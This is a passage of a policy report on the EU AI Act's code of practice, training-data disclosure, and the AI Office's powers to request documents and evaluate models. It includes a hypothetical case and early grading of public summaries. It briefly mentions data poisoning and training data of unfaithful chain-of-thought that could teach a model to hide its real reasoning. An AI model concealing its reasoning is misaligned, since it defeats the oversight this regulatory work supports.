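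*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) removed "strictly" from the commitment itself and added that the AI Office could request "any additional information" it needed, but kept "strictly necessary" in the introductory note and on the form that companies fill in. A company could quote the note to resist a broad request that the Office based on the commitment, but neither text would settle the dispute, because the Office's power to demand documents comes from the Act.

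### What happened to the data entries in the documentation

The table leaves out some of the changes that matter most for safety, which the drafters made to the list of facts that companies must record. Under the December 2024 draft, the AI Office could have requested the fraction of the data that came from each source and method of collection. That would have shown, for instance, that a company took 60% of its text from the web and 15% from another AI model. The drafters removed this entry in March 2025. On the final form, companies give the total number of data points in the training, testing and validation data and tick boxes for the kinds of source, so a company that generated 1% of its data with a stronger model ticks the same box as one that generated half of its data that way.

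The treatment of dangerous content also changed. The December list had an entry for methods of dealing with "other types of potentially harmful data", besides child sexual abuse material, personal data and similar categories. In March the entry covered "illegal or harmful content". The July form covers sources that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses", such as illegal content, abusive imagery and personal data.

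A lawful paper on making a virus more transmissible was easy to classify as "harmful". It is harder to classify as "unsuitable", because a provider could argue that the paper suits a model intended for scientific work. A provider that filtered out such papers should still mention the filter under data curation, but one that considered removing them and decided not to no longer has an obvious place to record that decision.

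These entries are also short. The form recommends 300 words on how the company obtained and selected its data, 200 on the data's scope, 300 on curation, 400 on unsuitable sources and 200 on bias. Companies may write more, but the recommended total is 1,400 words for a dataset that may contain trillions of tokens.

The drafters deleted the check on third-party datasets from the copyright chapter, but this loss is smaller than it seems. On the July form, companies still describe how they obtained the rights to third-party data, unless the public summary already explains this, and the AI Office can ask for that description. However, signatories no longer commit to testing whether a supplier's account is true.

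Companies will also keep old records for less time. Under the March 2025 draft, they would have kept previous versions of the documentation until ten years after withdrawing a model from the market. Under the final text, the ten years run from the model's release. A company that releases a model in 2026 and withdraws it in 2031 could therefore discard these records in 2036 instead of 2041. An investigator looking into harm from a model that had been on sale for many years might find that the company had lawfully discarded the earliest records.

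The December draft had also attached performance indicators to most copyright measures, and many of the indicators required documentation. For example, a large company would have had to keep its list of excluded piracy sites and a record of how it ensured lawful access to protected works. The drafters dropped the indicators in March and moved only some of their content into the measures. This reduced the number of copyright compliance records that companies would have to create and that safety staff might use.

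### From the template's outline to the final version

The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary itself, in parallel with the code. It held a public consultation from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. In January 2025 it showed an outline to the people working on the code. The European Commission later counted comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities.

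The outline that the law firm Slaughter and May described in early 2025 already had the final template's three sections. Providers would have stated the volume of data for each modality and broken it down by type, such as fiction, scientific texts and news. They would also have given identifiers, links and collection periods for the main public datasets, and listed the top 10% of scraped domains for each modality.

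The final template replaced the volumes with broad size bands and the breakdown by type with a general description. The provider makes one list of domains covering all modalities. Images and videos take up far more storage than text, so if a company ranked all its domains together by size, video sites could push scientific journals off the list, which may matter for specialised models. The Commission tried to prevent this by requiring the list to represent the different modalities, but it left the selection method to the provider.

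The list of domains survived lobbying at the same 10%, with the same lower figure for small firms. Developers had reason to dislike it, because it is the most specific thing they must publish. The Commission also added a question about removing illegal content, which does not appear in Slaughter and May's account of the outline.

Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had published a blueprint in 2024 that was more demanding than the official template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compares the two and concludes that the template "significantly dilutes" the transparency needed to hold providers accountable. The blueprint called for precise figures on the size, composition and provenance of datasets, while the template accepts approximate ranges. With the blueprint's figures, an outsider could have seen how much of a company's data was scientific writing and tracked that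 share from one model to the next.

The Commission did not require fuller disclosure, mainly to protect trade secrets. Open Future replies that a properly completed summary would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the leading developers all pretrain their models on much the same public material. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical.

This reply is persuasive for web data but weaker for other data. Companies that start from the same web pages can still filter them differently, buy different archives and generate different synthetic data. Those choices are the most likely to be real trade secrets, and they are also what a safety regulator most wants to know about. The stronger case is for giving the regulator this information in confidence, which the public template was never designed to do.

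### Training data in the safety and security chapter

The code's third chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and deals with training data in three places. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists reviews of training data among the ways a company can gather information about a risk. Its example is checking for signs of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data to corrupt the model.

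The chapter also lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among its examples of safety measures. Its example of data to filter is "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written reasoning steps that do not reflect how a model reached its answer, rather than material on biology or weapons. A model trained on many of these traces might learn to hide its real reasoning. Signatories can choose other safety measures, so they are not required to filter anything.

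The third provision matters most in practice. Before a company releases a systemic-risk model, it must send the AI Office a model report. The report describes at a high level how the company developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how these differ from those of its other models. It must also document how the company analysed and reduced the risks, so a virology filter belongs in the report if a laboratory relies on it to argue that its model is safe.

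Under a safety commitment, the AI Office receives some account of a frontier model's training data before release, without having to ask. The transparency chapter provides for no such routine disclosure. The description is only "high-level", so officials may still need the technical documentation to learn how many data points there were or how the company obtained them. For the leading laboratories, the data duties therefore add detail to what the Office already learns through the safety rules. For models below the systemic-risk class, there is no model report, so the Office has to know what to ask for.

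### Pressure from companies and governments

The code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. COMMUNIA attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders. Companies then had 23 days with the code before their duties began, and nine days with the final template.

Large developers' most common complaint was that the code created new obligations instead of explaining existing ones. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), many of them had indicated by the spring that, for this reason, they would not sign. They also objected to the December draft's commitment to make best efforts to prevent "overfitting", in which a model fits its training data so closely that it may reproduce that data. Large providers said that the term was too vague and that a model needed some overfitting to work well. The drafters switched to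 "memorizes" in March and finally settled on technical safeguards against infringing outputs.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the code because it created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the company's concerns included departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the code placed a disproportionate burden on providers.

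The cost argument was more sympathetic when small firms made it. The December draft exempted them from keeping several records, such as documentation of their own dataset checks. Under the final text, measures should be proportionate to a provider's size. The burden on small firms was one reason to write less into the code, but it cannot explain why the drafters also removed the dataset check for the largest companies.

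Some companies wanted more time instead of different rules. In early July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the Act for two years, among them the duties on GPAI models. The Commission refused, and the duties began on schedule in August. Mistral signed the code anyway, so a company that asks for a delay may still accept the rules once they apply.

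The US government also objected. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. These objections were to the overall approach to AI and did not single out training data. They added to the pressure on the Commission while the experts were finishing the text, but they do not explain why any particular copyright measure changed.

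Developers had good opportunities to make their case. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* announced workshops with model providers for January 2025, separate from the working group meetings open to the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that this gave large companies privileged access.

However, access does not prove that companies influenced a specific clause, and other groups also won changes. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders both asked for a firmer commitment to obey opt-outs that do not use robots.txt. Under the March draft, companies had to make "best efforts" to comply with these opt-outs. Under the July version, they committed to comply outright if a recognised standards body had adopted the method, or if it was technically workable, widely used and generally agreed. Weaker copyright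 rules also had some support outside industry. COMMUNIA opposed output filters on behalf of users and welcomed their removal.

### Creators and campaigners on the other side

Developers called the code excessive, but creators' organisations thought it gave them too little. At the end of July 2025, a broad coalition of authors', publishers', music and film organisations issued a joint statement rejecting the code, the guidelines and the template. The coalition said that the Commission had largely ignored the people the rules were supposed to protect, and that the result benefited only AI companies.

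Their more specific objections had some effect. Rättighetsalliansen had protested that the March draft let companies refuse complaints that were "excessive", in particular through repetition. The final version lets a company refuse a complaint only if it is manifestly unfounded or if the company has already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. Companies must handle the rest diligently and within a reasonable time.

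The template disappointed creators for a different reason. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, lawyers at William Fry, write in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (2025) that rightsholders still cannot tell whether a company used a particular work. The template also provides no independent check on whether a company found and respected opt-outs. The lawyers expect it to help large publishers and intermediaries, which can negotiate licences in bulk, more than individual creators.

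Other campaigners worried about public accountability in general. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office in March 2025 that the draft requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected that the transparency section would require providers to publish little more than contact details. That was a fair description of what the public would receive under that section, but regulators could request more.

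Some of what the creators wanted, such as independent checks and precise figures on the composition of training data, would have helped a safety regulator's biosecurity specialists as much as publishers. But creators need the information to be public so that they can sue or negotiate, while a safety regulator has good reason to keep some of it secret, because a public index of the most hazardous papers in a training set would itself be a risk.

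### What the signatures suggest

Meta was absent from Soares's 2026 list of signatories, as it had been from the Commission's first list in August 2025. On both lists, xAI (the maker of the Grok models, which Soares lists as X) had signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither company had signed more as enforcement approached.

xAI's choice is awkward for the foothold claim. It is natural to think of data disclosure as an easy first step, since describing a dataset seems less intrusive than testing a model for dangerous abilities or delaying its release. Yet xAI accepted the chapter that requires tests, security measures and a justification for each release, and refused the two chapters on documents and copyright. In its announcement it said that it supported AI safety, called the copyright provisions "over-reach" and described other requirements as "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

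The copyright chapter is a poor test of companies' attitudes to disclosure because most of it concerns conduct. Signatories promise to respect paywalls, avoid recognised piracy sites, obey opt-outs, prevent infringing outputs and answer complaints. A company could refuse these terms because it wants to keep collecting data freely, but have no objection to describing the data to a regulator. xAI agreed to describe its training data to the AI Office when it signed the safety chapter, which requires this in every model report.

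xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter is harder to explain, because that chapter deals almost entirely with confidential records and has little to do with copyright. xAI may have seen no advantage in signing, since Article 53 binds it anyway and the Act allows a company to show compliance by other means. But the same is true of the safety duties, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Perhaps that chapter was easier for it to sign. The company had already published a draft framework for managing risks, and refusing would have been embarrassing because its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about dangerous AI for years.

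Fear of lawsuits is another possible reason. Scannell et al. point out that a public account of training data could expose a company to lawsuits in the United States, where courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. A safety report to the AI Office carries less of this risk because it is confidential. xAI later sued to block California's training data law, which fits this explanation, although a company can also bring such a case on principle.

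The other companies' behaviour partly supports the inference. Google, like xAI, singled out copyright for criticism, along with trade secrets, and both concern data rules more than safety rules. But Google signed all three chapters, and Meta rejected all three, including the safety chapter. One company's split signature cannot show that frontier developers in general find data duties harder to accept than safety duties.

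The drafting history suggests that companies resist publishing information more than they resist giving it to a regulator, whatever the subject. Developers avoided a firm promise to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and they also got the promise to publish safety information narrowed. Wolters Kluwer notes that by March 2025 providers of systemic-risk models had to publish their safety documents only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risks. Every version kept the confidential technical documentation, although with fewer details about the data. If data duties do give outsiders a view of frontier development, that view is more likely to come from the documentation that the AI Office can request than from anything the public can read.

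## When may the AI Office go from asking for documents to examining a model?

If a provider's answers are insufficient to judge whether it complies with the AI Act, the AI Office may examine the model itself, even if it first asked about training data. The Office must have requested information first, so a vague public summary is not enough on its own. For systemic-risk models, it can also start an examination without asking for any documents. No court has ruled on these powers, so lawyers have to infer some of the limits from the Act's wording and older competition cases.

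### Who can prompt an investigation

The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. Under Article 88, however, only the Commission can enforce the rules on GPAI models, and it gives this work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs help with its own case can ask the Commission to use its powers, for example when the authority cannot get information about the model inside a recruitment tool.

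Downstream developers can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report that a provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, an alert must be backed by a simple majority of the panel's members, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

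Publishers and authors have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model. The institute suggests that they could complain to a national authority, which would have to take the complaint into account, but acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed.

### The steps from a question to a fine

| Step | When the AI Office may use it | The provider's protections | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
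| Structured dialogue | Before a request for information, a request for access or a measure | No duty to offer commitments | No specific fine |
| Request for information | To obtain the Article 53 and 55 documents, or anything else necessary to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | A fine for failing to comply, or for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Model evaluation | If the information gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | A stated legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and a chance to object to outside experts | A fine for withholding access |
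| Corrective measure | Where "necessary and appropriate"; measures against a systemic risk also need an evaluation that raised serious concern | A chance to be heard first, except in an emergency | A fine for failing to comply |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" | A chance to be heard first, except in an emergency | A fine for failing to comply |
| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, access to the file, and court review | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

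The process usually starts informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough.

The Act provides for a structured dialogue before each formal step. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office can use this dialogue to ask about internal testing and safeguards against systemic risks. A case that began with a question about data could therefore turn to safety. The provider of a model not classified as posing systemic risk could reply that it has no duty to maintain such safeguards. No provision sets a specific fine for refusing to take part, but the Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the Commission can fine a company for breaching its general duty to cooperate.

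**Requests for information** can cover the documents that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance with the Act as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office could therefore ask a frontier laboratory, in one letter, how it filtered its training data and how it tested the finished model. *The EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that similar requests in competition cases can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts.

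Companies have some protection against incriminating themselves. In Case 27/88, a competition case reproduced by Sdu, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over facts and documents, even if they help prove an infringement, but must respect the company's rights of defence. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, officials could demand a company's filtering logs but could not make it confess to breaking the law.

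**Corrective measures** are easier to order for data duties than for safety duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may tell a provider to comply with Article 53 where necessary and appropriate. It may demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office could therefore make a company complete its account of its training data from documents alone, but would usually have to examine the model before ordering stronger safeguards. It would not need an evaluation to fine a company for breaching its safety duties.

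Withdrawal has no extra condition, so in theory the Commission could take a model off the market over a missing document. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably reject a withdrawal unless the omission hid something serious. The provider of a systemic-risk model can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for GPAI models, also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

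The wording does not require the breach to have caused the risk. A missing technical file might therefore be enough if the danger were urgent, although this is an inference. A provider might object that the Act authorised the Commission only to write procedures for evaluations and fines, not to create a new power to stop sales.

**Fines** under the European Commission's *Article 101* have the same maximum for every kind of breach, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the article doesn't include one. The fixed amount matters most to smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million.

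A company can reply to the preliminary findings in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms, while the company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' secrets removed. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. A court challenge to a Commission decision suspends the period, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by keeping the case in court.

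### Simple requests and binding decisions

EU investigators can often ask for information in two ways. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct and not misleading. A binding decision requires the company to answer in full, and can be challenged in court. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this distinction to the AI Act for certain AI systems.

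For models, Article 91 allows only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, so in practice it works much like a binding decision. But the AI Office does not have to tell the provider about any right to go to court, although it must do so when it issues a decision about an AI system. It is unsettled whether a provider can challenge an Article 91 request immediately or can do so only by refusing to answer and then contesting the fine.

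It is also unclear whether the Commission can impose daily penalties on model providers. For AI systems, the Omnibus allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover while a company fails to comply with a decision. For model providers, Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules on setting amounts, but it expressly gives the Commission only the power to impose fines. A model provider that doesn't respond may therefore face a single fine rather than a penalty that increases each day.

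A request for access to a model is more formal than a request for documents. The procedural rules treat an access request as a decision, which must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The provider should therefore be able to challenge it in court before any fine.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for a model evaluation. On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

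| | Checking compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | Investigating systemic risk, Article 92(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any GPAI model | Systemic-risk models only |
| Earlier step | A request for information that produced insufficient information | None required |
| Question for officials | Does the provider meet its obligations? | Does the model pose a systemic risk in the EU? |
| Typical trigger | Incomplete or unconvincing documentation | An alert from the scientific panel |
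| Role of training data | The doubt may concern the data records themselves | The data may suggest that the model has a dangerous ability |

For an evaluation on the second ground, the AI Office can act on its own suspicion, a whistleblower's report or an alert from the scientific panel. Christoph's summary describes the panel's alert as a condition, but Article 92 introduces alerts with "in particular", so they are only the leading example.

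Data duties therefore matter less for evaluations of frontier models than the foothold claim suggests. If officials worry that a systemic-risk model could help someone make a biological weapon, they can start an evaluation for that reason alone.

The AI Office may examine a model below the systemic-risk class only to check compliance. The provider's main obligations are those in Article 53, so the Office can realistically examine the model only if it doubts the provider's documents. If the model is open-source and exempt from technical documentation, the Office can check only the copyright policy and the public summary.

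The AI Office may be able to justify examining a model more easily when it doubts test results than when it doubts claims about training data. Suppose a company reported in its technical documentation that its model was poor at planning virus experiments, and the AI Office had reason to doubt the claim. Officials could ask for the test records, but rerunning the test would be the most direct check. Legally they would be checking a document, although the work would be the same as a safety test.

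Safety measures could also follow from a compliance evaluation. Article 93 allows them when an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92" raises a serious concern of systemic risk, and it does not require the evaluation to have begun on the systemic-risk ground. This argument is fairly strong for a systemic-risk model but weaker for a less capable one, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the abilities of the most advanced models.

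The Commission could overcome that difficulty by designating the model as a systemic-risk model. It can do this even if the model is below the computing threshold, as long as its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality and size of the training dataset, so a record of the training data could help bring a model under the safety rules. This is probably the most direct legal link between the disclosure duties and the safety duties.

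### What access to a model includes

The procedural rules allow officials to access the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging, which would otherwise let the company see which dangerous abilities officials were testing.

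The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the AI Office cannot demand all of this automatically. If officials wanted to know whether a model refuses to write malware, ordinary access through its programming interface might be enough. If they suspected that the model could still write malware despite its refusals, they would have a better case for asking for the weights.

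The rules do not mention access to training data. But their list of kinds of access is open-ended, and some of a provider's employees can look at its training data, so the AI Office could argue that employee-level access includes that data. The provider could reply that the dataset is not part of the model. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by requesting a sample of the data as "additional information" under Article 91, if it could show that it needed the sample to assess compliance.

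Access to source code is also likely to cause disputes. Under Article 74, national authorities may see the source code of a high-risk AI system only if this is necessary to assess its conformity and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such condition for models. Perhaps the legislators deliberately gave the Commission more freedom, but a provider would argue that source code is equally sensitive in both cases and that proportionality requires the same restraint.

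### A worked case: vague answers from Larkfield

Larkfield is the invented company whose text model is below the systemic-risk threshold and whose staff removed half the virology research from its training data. Suppose its public summary describes the web data only as "publicly available text" and omits the required list of domains. The AI Office can tell Larkfield to correct the summary, but it cannot yet demand access to the model because it has not gathered any information under Article 91.

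The Office then requests the technical documentation and asks how Larkfield selected and filtered scientific text. It states that its purpose is to check compliance with Article 53. Larkfield replies that it used "industry-standard methods to remove harmful content" and ignores a question about what those methods removed.

Officials can now propose a fine for the incomplete answer, ask again, or consult the Board and begin an evaluation. Article 92 does not require them to exhaust written questions first, but they must give reasons for requesting access, and a court would probably want to know why a second letter would not have been enough. They would be safer sending one precise follow-up question and requesting access only if Larkfield evaded that too.

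The AI Office could then probably demand access, but it would have to choose a type of access that helps answer its question. Officials could test the model on virology to learn roughly how well it answers questions on the subject, but not whether Larkfield's list of domains was complete or whether a correct answer came from a research paper or a textbook.

The code for Larkfield's filter would be more useful, because it would show which papers the company meant to remove. Article 92 mentions source code, but no court has decided whether this includes software that prepared the data before training. Larkfield could argue that the filter is not part of the finished model. The AI Office could reply that it needs the code to check how the technical documentation describes the filtering. It could also request the code under Article 91. A request for the filter's code alone would be easier to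 justify as proportionate than a request for all of Larkfield's software.

Asking how a filter treats a whole category of research is not the work-by-work copyright check that recital 108 rules out, though Larkfield might also cite that recital to object.

The age of Larkfield's model could delay the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models are still covered by the transition period for older models. If Larkfield's model were still covered, the AI Office could not yet treat Larkfield's poor records as a breach.

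### Using the findings in a safety case

Suppose the tests show that Larkfield's model gives accurate help with growing a dangerous virus. The AI Office obtained this result to check documents but now wants to use it to demand better safeguards. The Act has no explicit rule on reusing results this way in model investigations.

The requirement to state a purpose is a reason not to let officials reuse information freely. A company answering questions about its records may not realise that officials could use the answers in a different case, and it might prepare its defence differently if it knew. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, authorities may also request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once it is no longer needed for the purpose for which they obtained it.

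Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle. Article 78 protects trade secrets from disclosure, but does not expressly stop one team in the AI Office from showing a file to another. The deletion rule could cause more trouble. If the Office closed Larkfield's documentation case, it might have to delete the filtering records before safety staff realised they needed them.

EU competition law offers the closest guidance. Its first enforcement regulation, Regulation No 17, expressly prohibited the Commission from using information for any purpose other than the one stated in its request. In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the European Court of Justice applied that limit to material from investigations, but allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry when it found signs of another infringement by chance.

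In Case C-67/91, which Lexploria summarises, the Court also distinguished between using information as proof and using it as a lead. National authorities could not use companies' unpublished replies to the Commission as evidence in their own cases, but they could treat the information as grounds for opening a case.

If a court followed these cases under the AI Act, officials could treat the virus result as a lead, open a safety inquiry, state the new purpose and request the same material again. The company would have to answer, so the AI Office would mainly lose time. This is an inference. The rules on models contain no equivalent of the old ban, so a court might allow more direct reuse.

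The Omnibus supports that more permissive reading. For AI systems, it limits the use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes both the data duties and the safety duties. Officials need the company's agreement to move information between an AI Act case and one under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The legislators therefore restricted reuse between the two laws, but not between articles of the AI Act. A provider could answer that the legislators wrote this rule for AI systems and left models under the stricter principle from competition law.

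Courts have also allowed one authority to use some evidence collected by another. Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies* describes a competition case in which the Commission relied on documents that Italian tax inspectors had found at the home and office of a Pacific Fruit employee. The Court found no general rule against using such material merely because another authority had obtained it for a different purpose. The AI Office could perhaps also use documents about training data from a national privacy regulator, if national law allowed the regulator to share them.

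For a systemic-risk model, the AI Office can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming both Article 53 and Article 55 in its first request. It would still have to show that each question was necessary for one of those purposes. A request that mentioned only copyright and then asked for biological test results would be easy to challenge.

Larkfield is harder to act against because Article 55 does not apply to it. The Commission would probably have to designate its model as a systemic-risk model and apply the safety duties from that point on. The Commission could not easily fine Larkfield for not assessing biological risks before it had a duty to do so.

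### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Omnibus gave the AI Office much stronger powers over certain AI systems. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot with its own interface and filters. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model. This rule has exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office also has sole supervision of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

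Articles 75a to 75d contain the new powers and safeguards. They do not apply to GPAI models as such, as the comparison shows.

| Power | GPAI models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | One compulsory kind | Simple request or binding decision |
| Inspection of premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU |
| Questions to staff on site | No express power | Yes |
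| Orders to preserve records | No express power | Yes |
| Binding commitments | For systemic-risk models, to address a systemic risk | Yes, to ensure compliance |
| Daily penalties | Unclear | Yes |
| Recovery of the AI Office's costs | No express power | Yes, in cases of non-compliance |

During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, examine and copy data, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms or records. If a company obstructs them, officials can get help from the police. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

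These powers would be very useful for checking a provider's account of its training data, because an official who could search the provider's servers would not have to trust its written description of a filter. Orrick noted before the Omnibus that the Commission had no direct power to inspect premises or conduct interviews unless it was acting as a market surveillance authority, and this remains true for models.

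An inspection of a chatbot's provider could still uncover records about the underlying model, since the same company makes both. Officials may examine material "relevant to the execution of their tasks", so they would need to connect the records to a duty that applies to the chatbot. They could then argue that they may use the records in a case about the model, because both cases come under the AI Act.

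The company would accuse the AI Office of using a system inspection to get around the limits on model investigations. A recital in the Omnibus gives that objection some support, because it forbids the AI Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a related power over systems. The recital does not mention models, so a court would have to extend the principle to them.

One new prohibition gives inspectors a legitimate reason to ask about training data. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if they intend this use or lack adequate safeguards against it. The Omnibus lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards. An inspector checking an image generator could therefore ask whether its developer removed abusive images from the training data, but would have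 no similar reason to ask about virology papers.

Another limit is that officials can enter premises only in the EU. An American developer's European office might have only a legal or sales team, so officials might have to request the engineers' records from California. Inspectors also have fewer duties to enforce for now because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed.

### Separate procedures for systems and models

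The Commission is writing separate procedural rules for the new cases about AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft implementing regulation under Articles 75c and 75d on 12 October 2026. The draft covers access to evidence, protection of business secrets and time limits for fines. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for fines, up to ten years in total. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of 2026.

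The draft does not extend inspections to models or change the conditions for a model evaluation. Those cases come under the implementing regulation of July 2026, which entered into force on 10 August, two weeks before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The draft and the July regulation have similar rules on access to evidence and time limits, but only the regulation has detailed rules on access to a model's code and weights and on choosing independent evaluators.

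### Staff and expertise

The AI Office may have too few people to use these powers often. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. In July 2026 the Office had 72 compliance and AI safety staff, fewer than half the recommended number even if all of them worked only on GPAI models. The 38 proposed posts would bring the total to 110.

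The Omnibus added AI systems to the Office's responsibilities, which increased its workload. It also requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it gives no figure and the resources are subject to the normal budget procedure. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but it has no express power to do so in cases about models, where an evaluation may need expensive computing power and specialist labour.

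Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly and find other experts through an open call or a standing list. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

Independence rules reduce the choice of experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. A firm that tested one laboratory's model in the spring might therefore be unsuitable to test a competitor's in the autumn, although the rule does not exclude it automatically. Christoph already considers qualified independent evaluators very scarce.

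These shortages affect data cases in particular. Evaluating Larkfield's model would require some of the same specialists as evaluating a frontier model, and officials would have to justify using them to check a mid-sized company's records. The AI Office therefore has good reason to settle most disputes about training data by letter, even where the Act would allow it to examine the model.

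## What have companies published, and how has the AI Office responded?

For at least seven months after the duty began in August 2025, the leading AI companies published no summary of their training content using the Commission's template. Most had published at least one by early August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine them. Later that month, the Office sent its first formal requests for information.

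These events are the first practical test of whether anything the AI Office learned or did in its work on data duties has helped it oversee safety.

### The first five summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Mistral with its 3-series models soon afterwards. Each company described its training data in a short passage of its ordinary documentation. The three passages, which Open Future reprinted, are little more than lists of categories. OpenAI said in a single sentence that it trained GPT-5 on public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. That is too little for a publisher to tell whether OpenAI had used a particular website, or for a biologist to tell how much scientific text was in the data. All three companies had signed the code of practice, so they had explicitly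 accepted the duty to publish a proper summary.

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* tried to find every published summary. The search used phrases such as "public summary of training content" and AI search tools, and covered model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. It began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. It then used the European Open Source AI Index to find models from smaller developers.

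This search found four labelled summaries and one doubtful case, a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted for its Phi-4 model. The card resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. The researchers graded it anyway because anyone looking through the model's repository would probably take it for the summary.

They graded each document on 242 metrics. Each metric checks one piece of information, so the provider's name and its contact details count separately. The largest groups cover general information (54) and scraped data (46), while user data has 14. An answer earns 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and the researchers weight it by importance. They leave out fields that do not apply to a model. They use the results to calculate a transparency score, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct,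 and a usefulness score, which measures whether readers can easily obtain and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant material |
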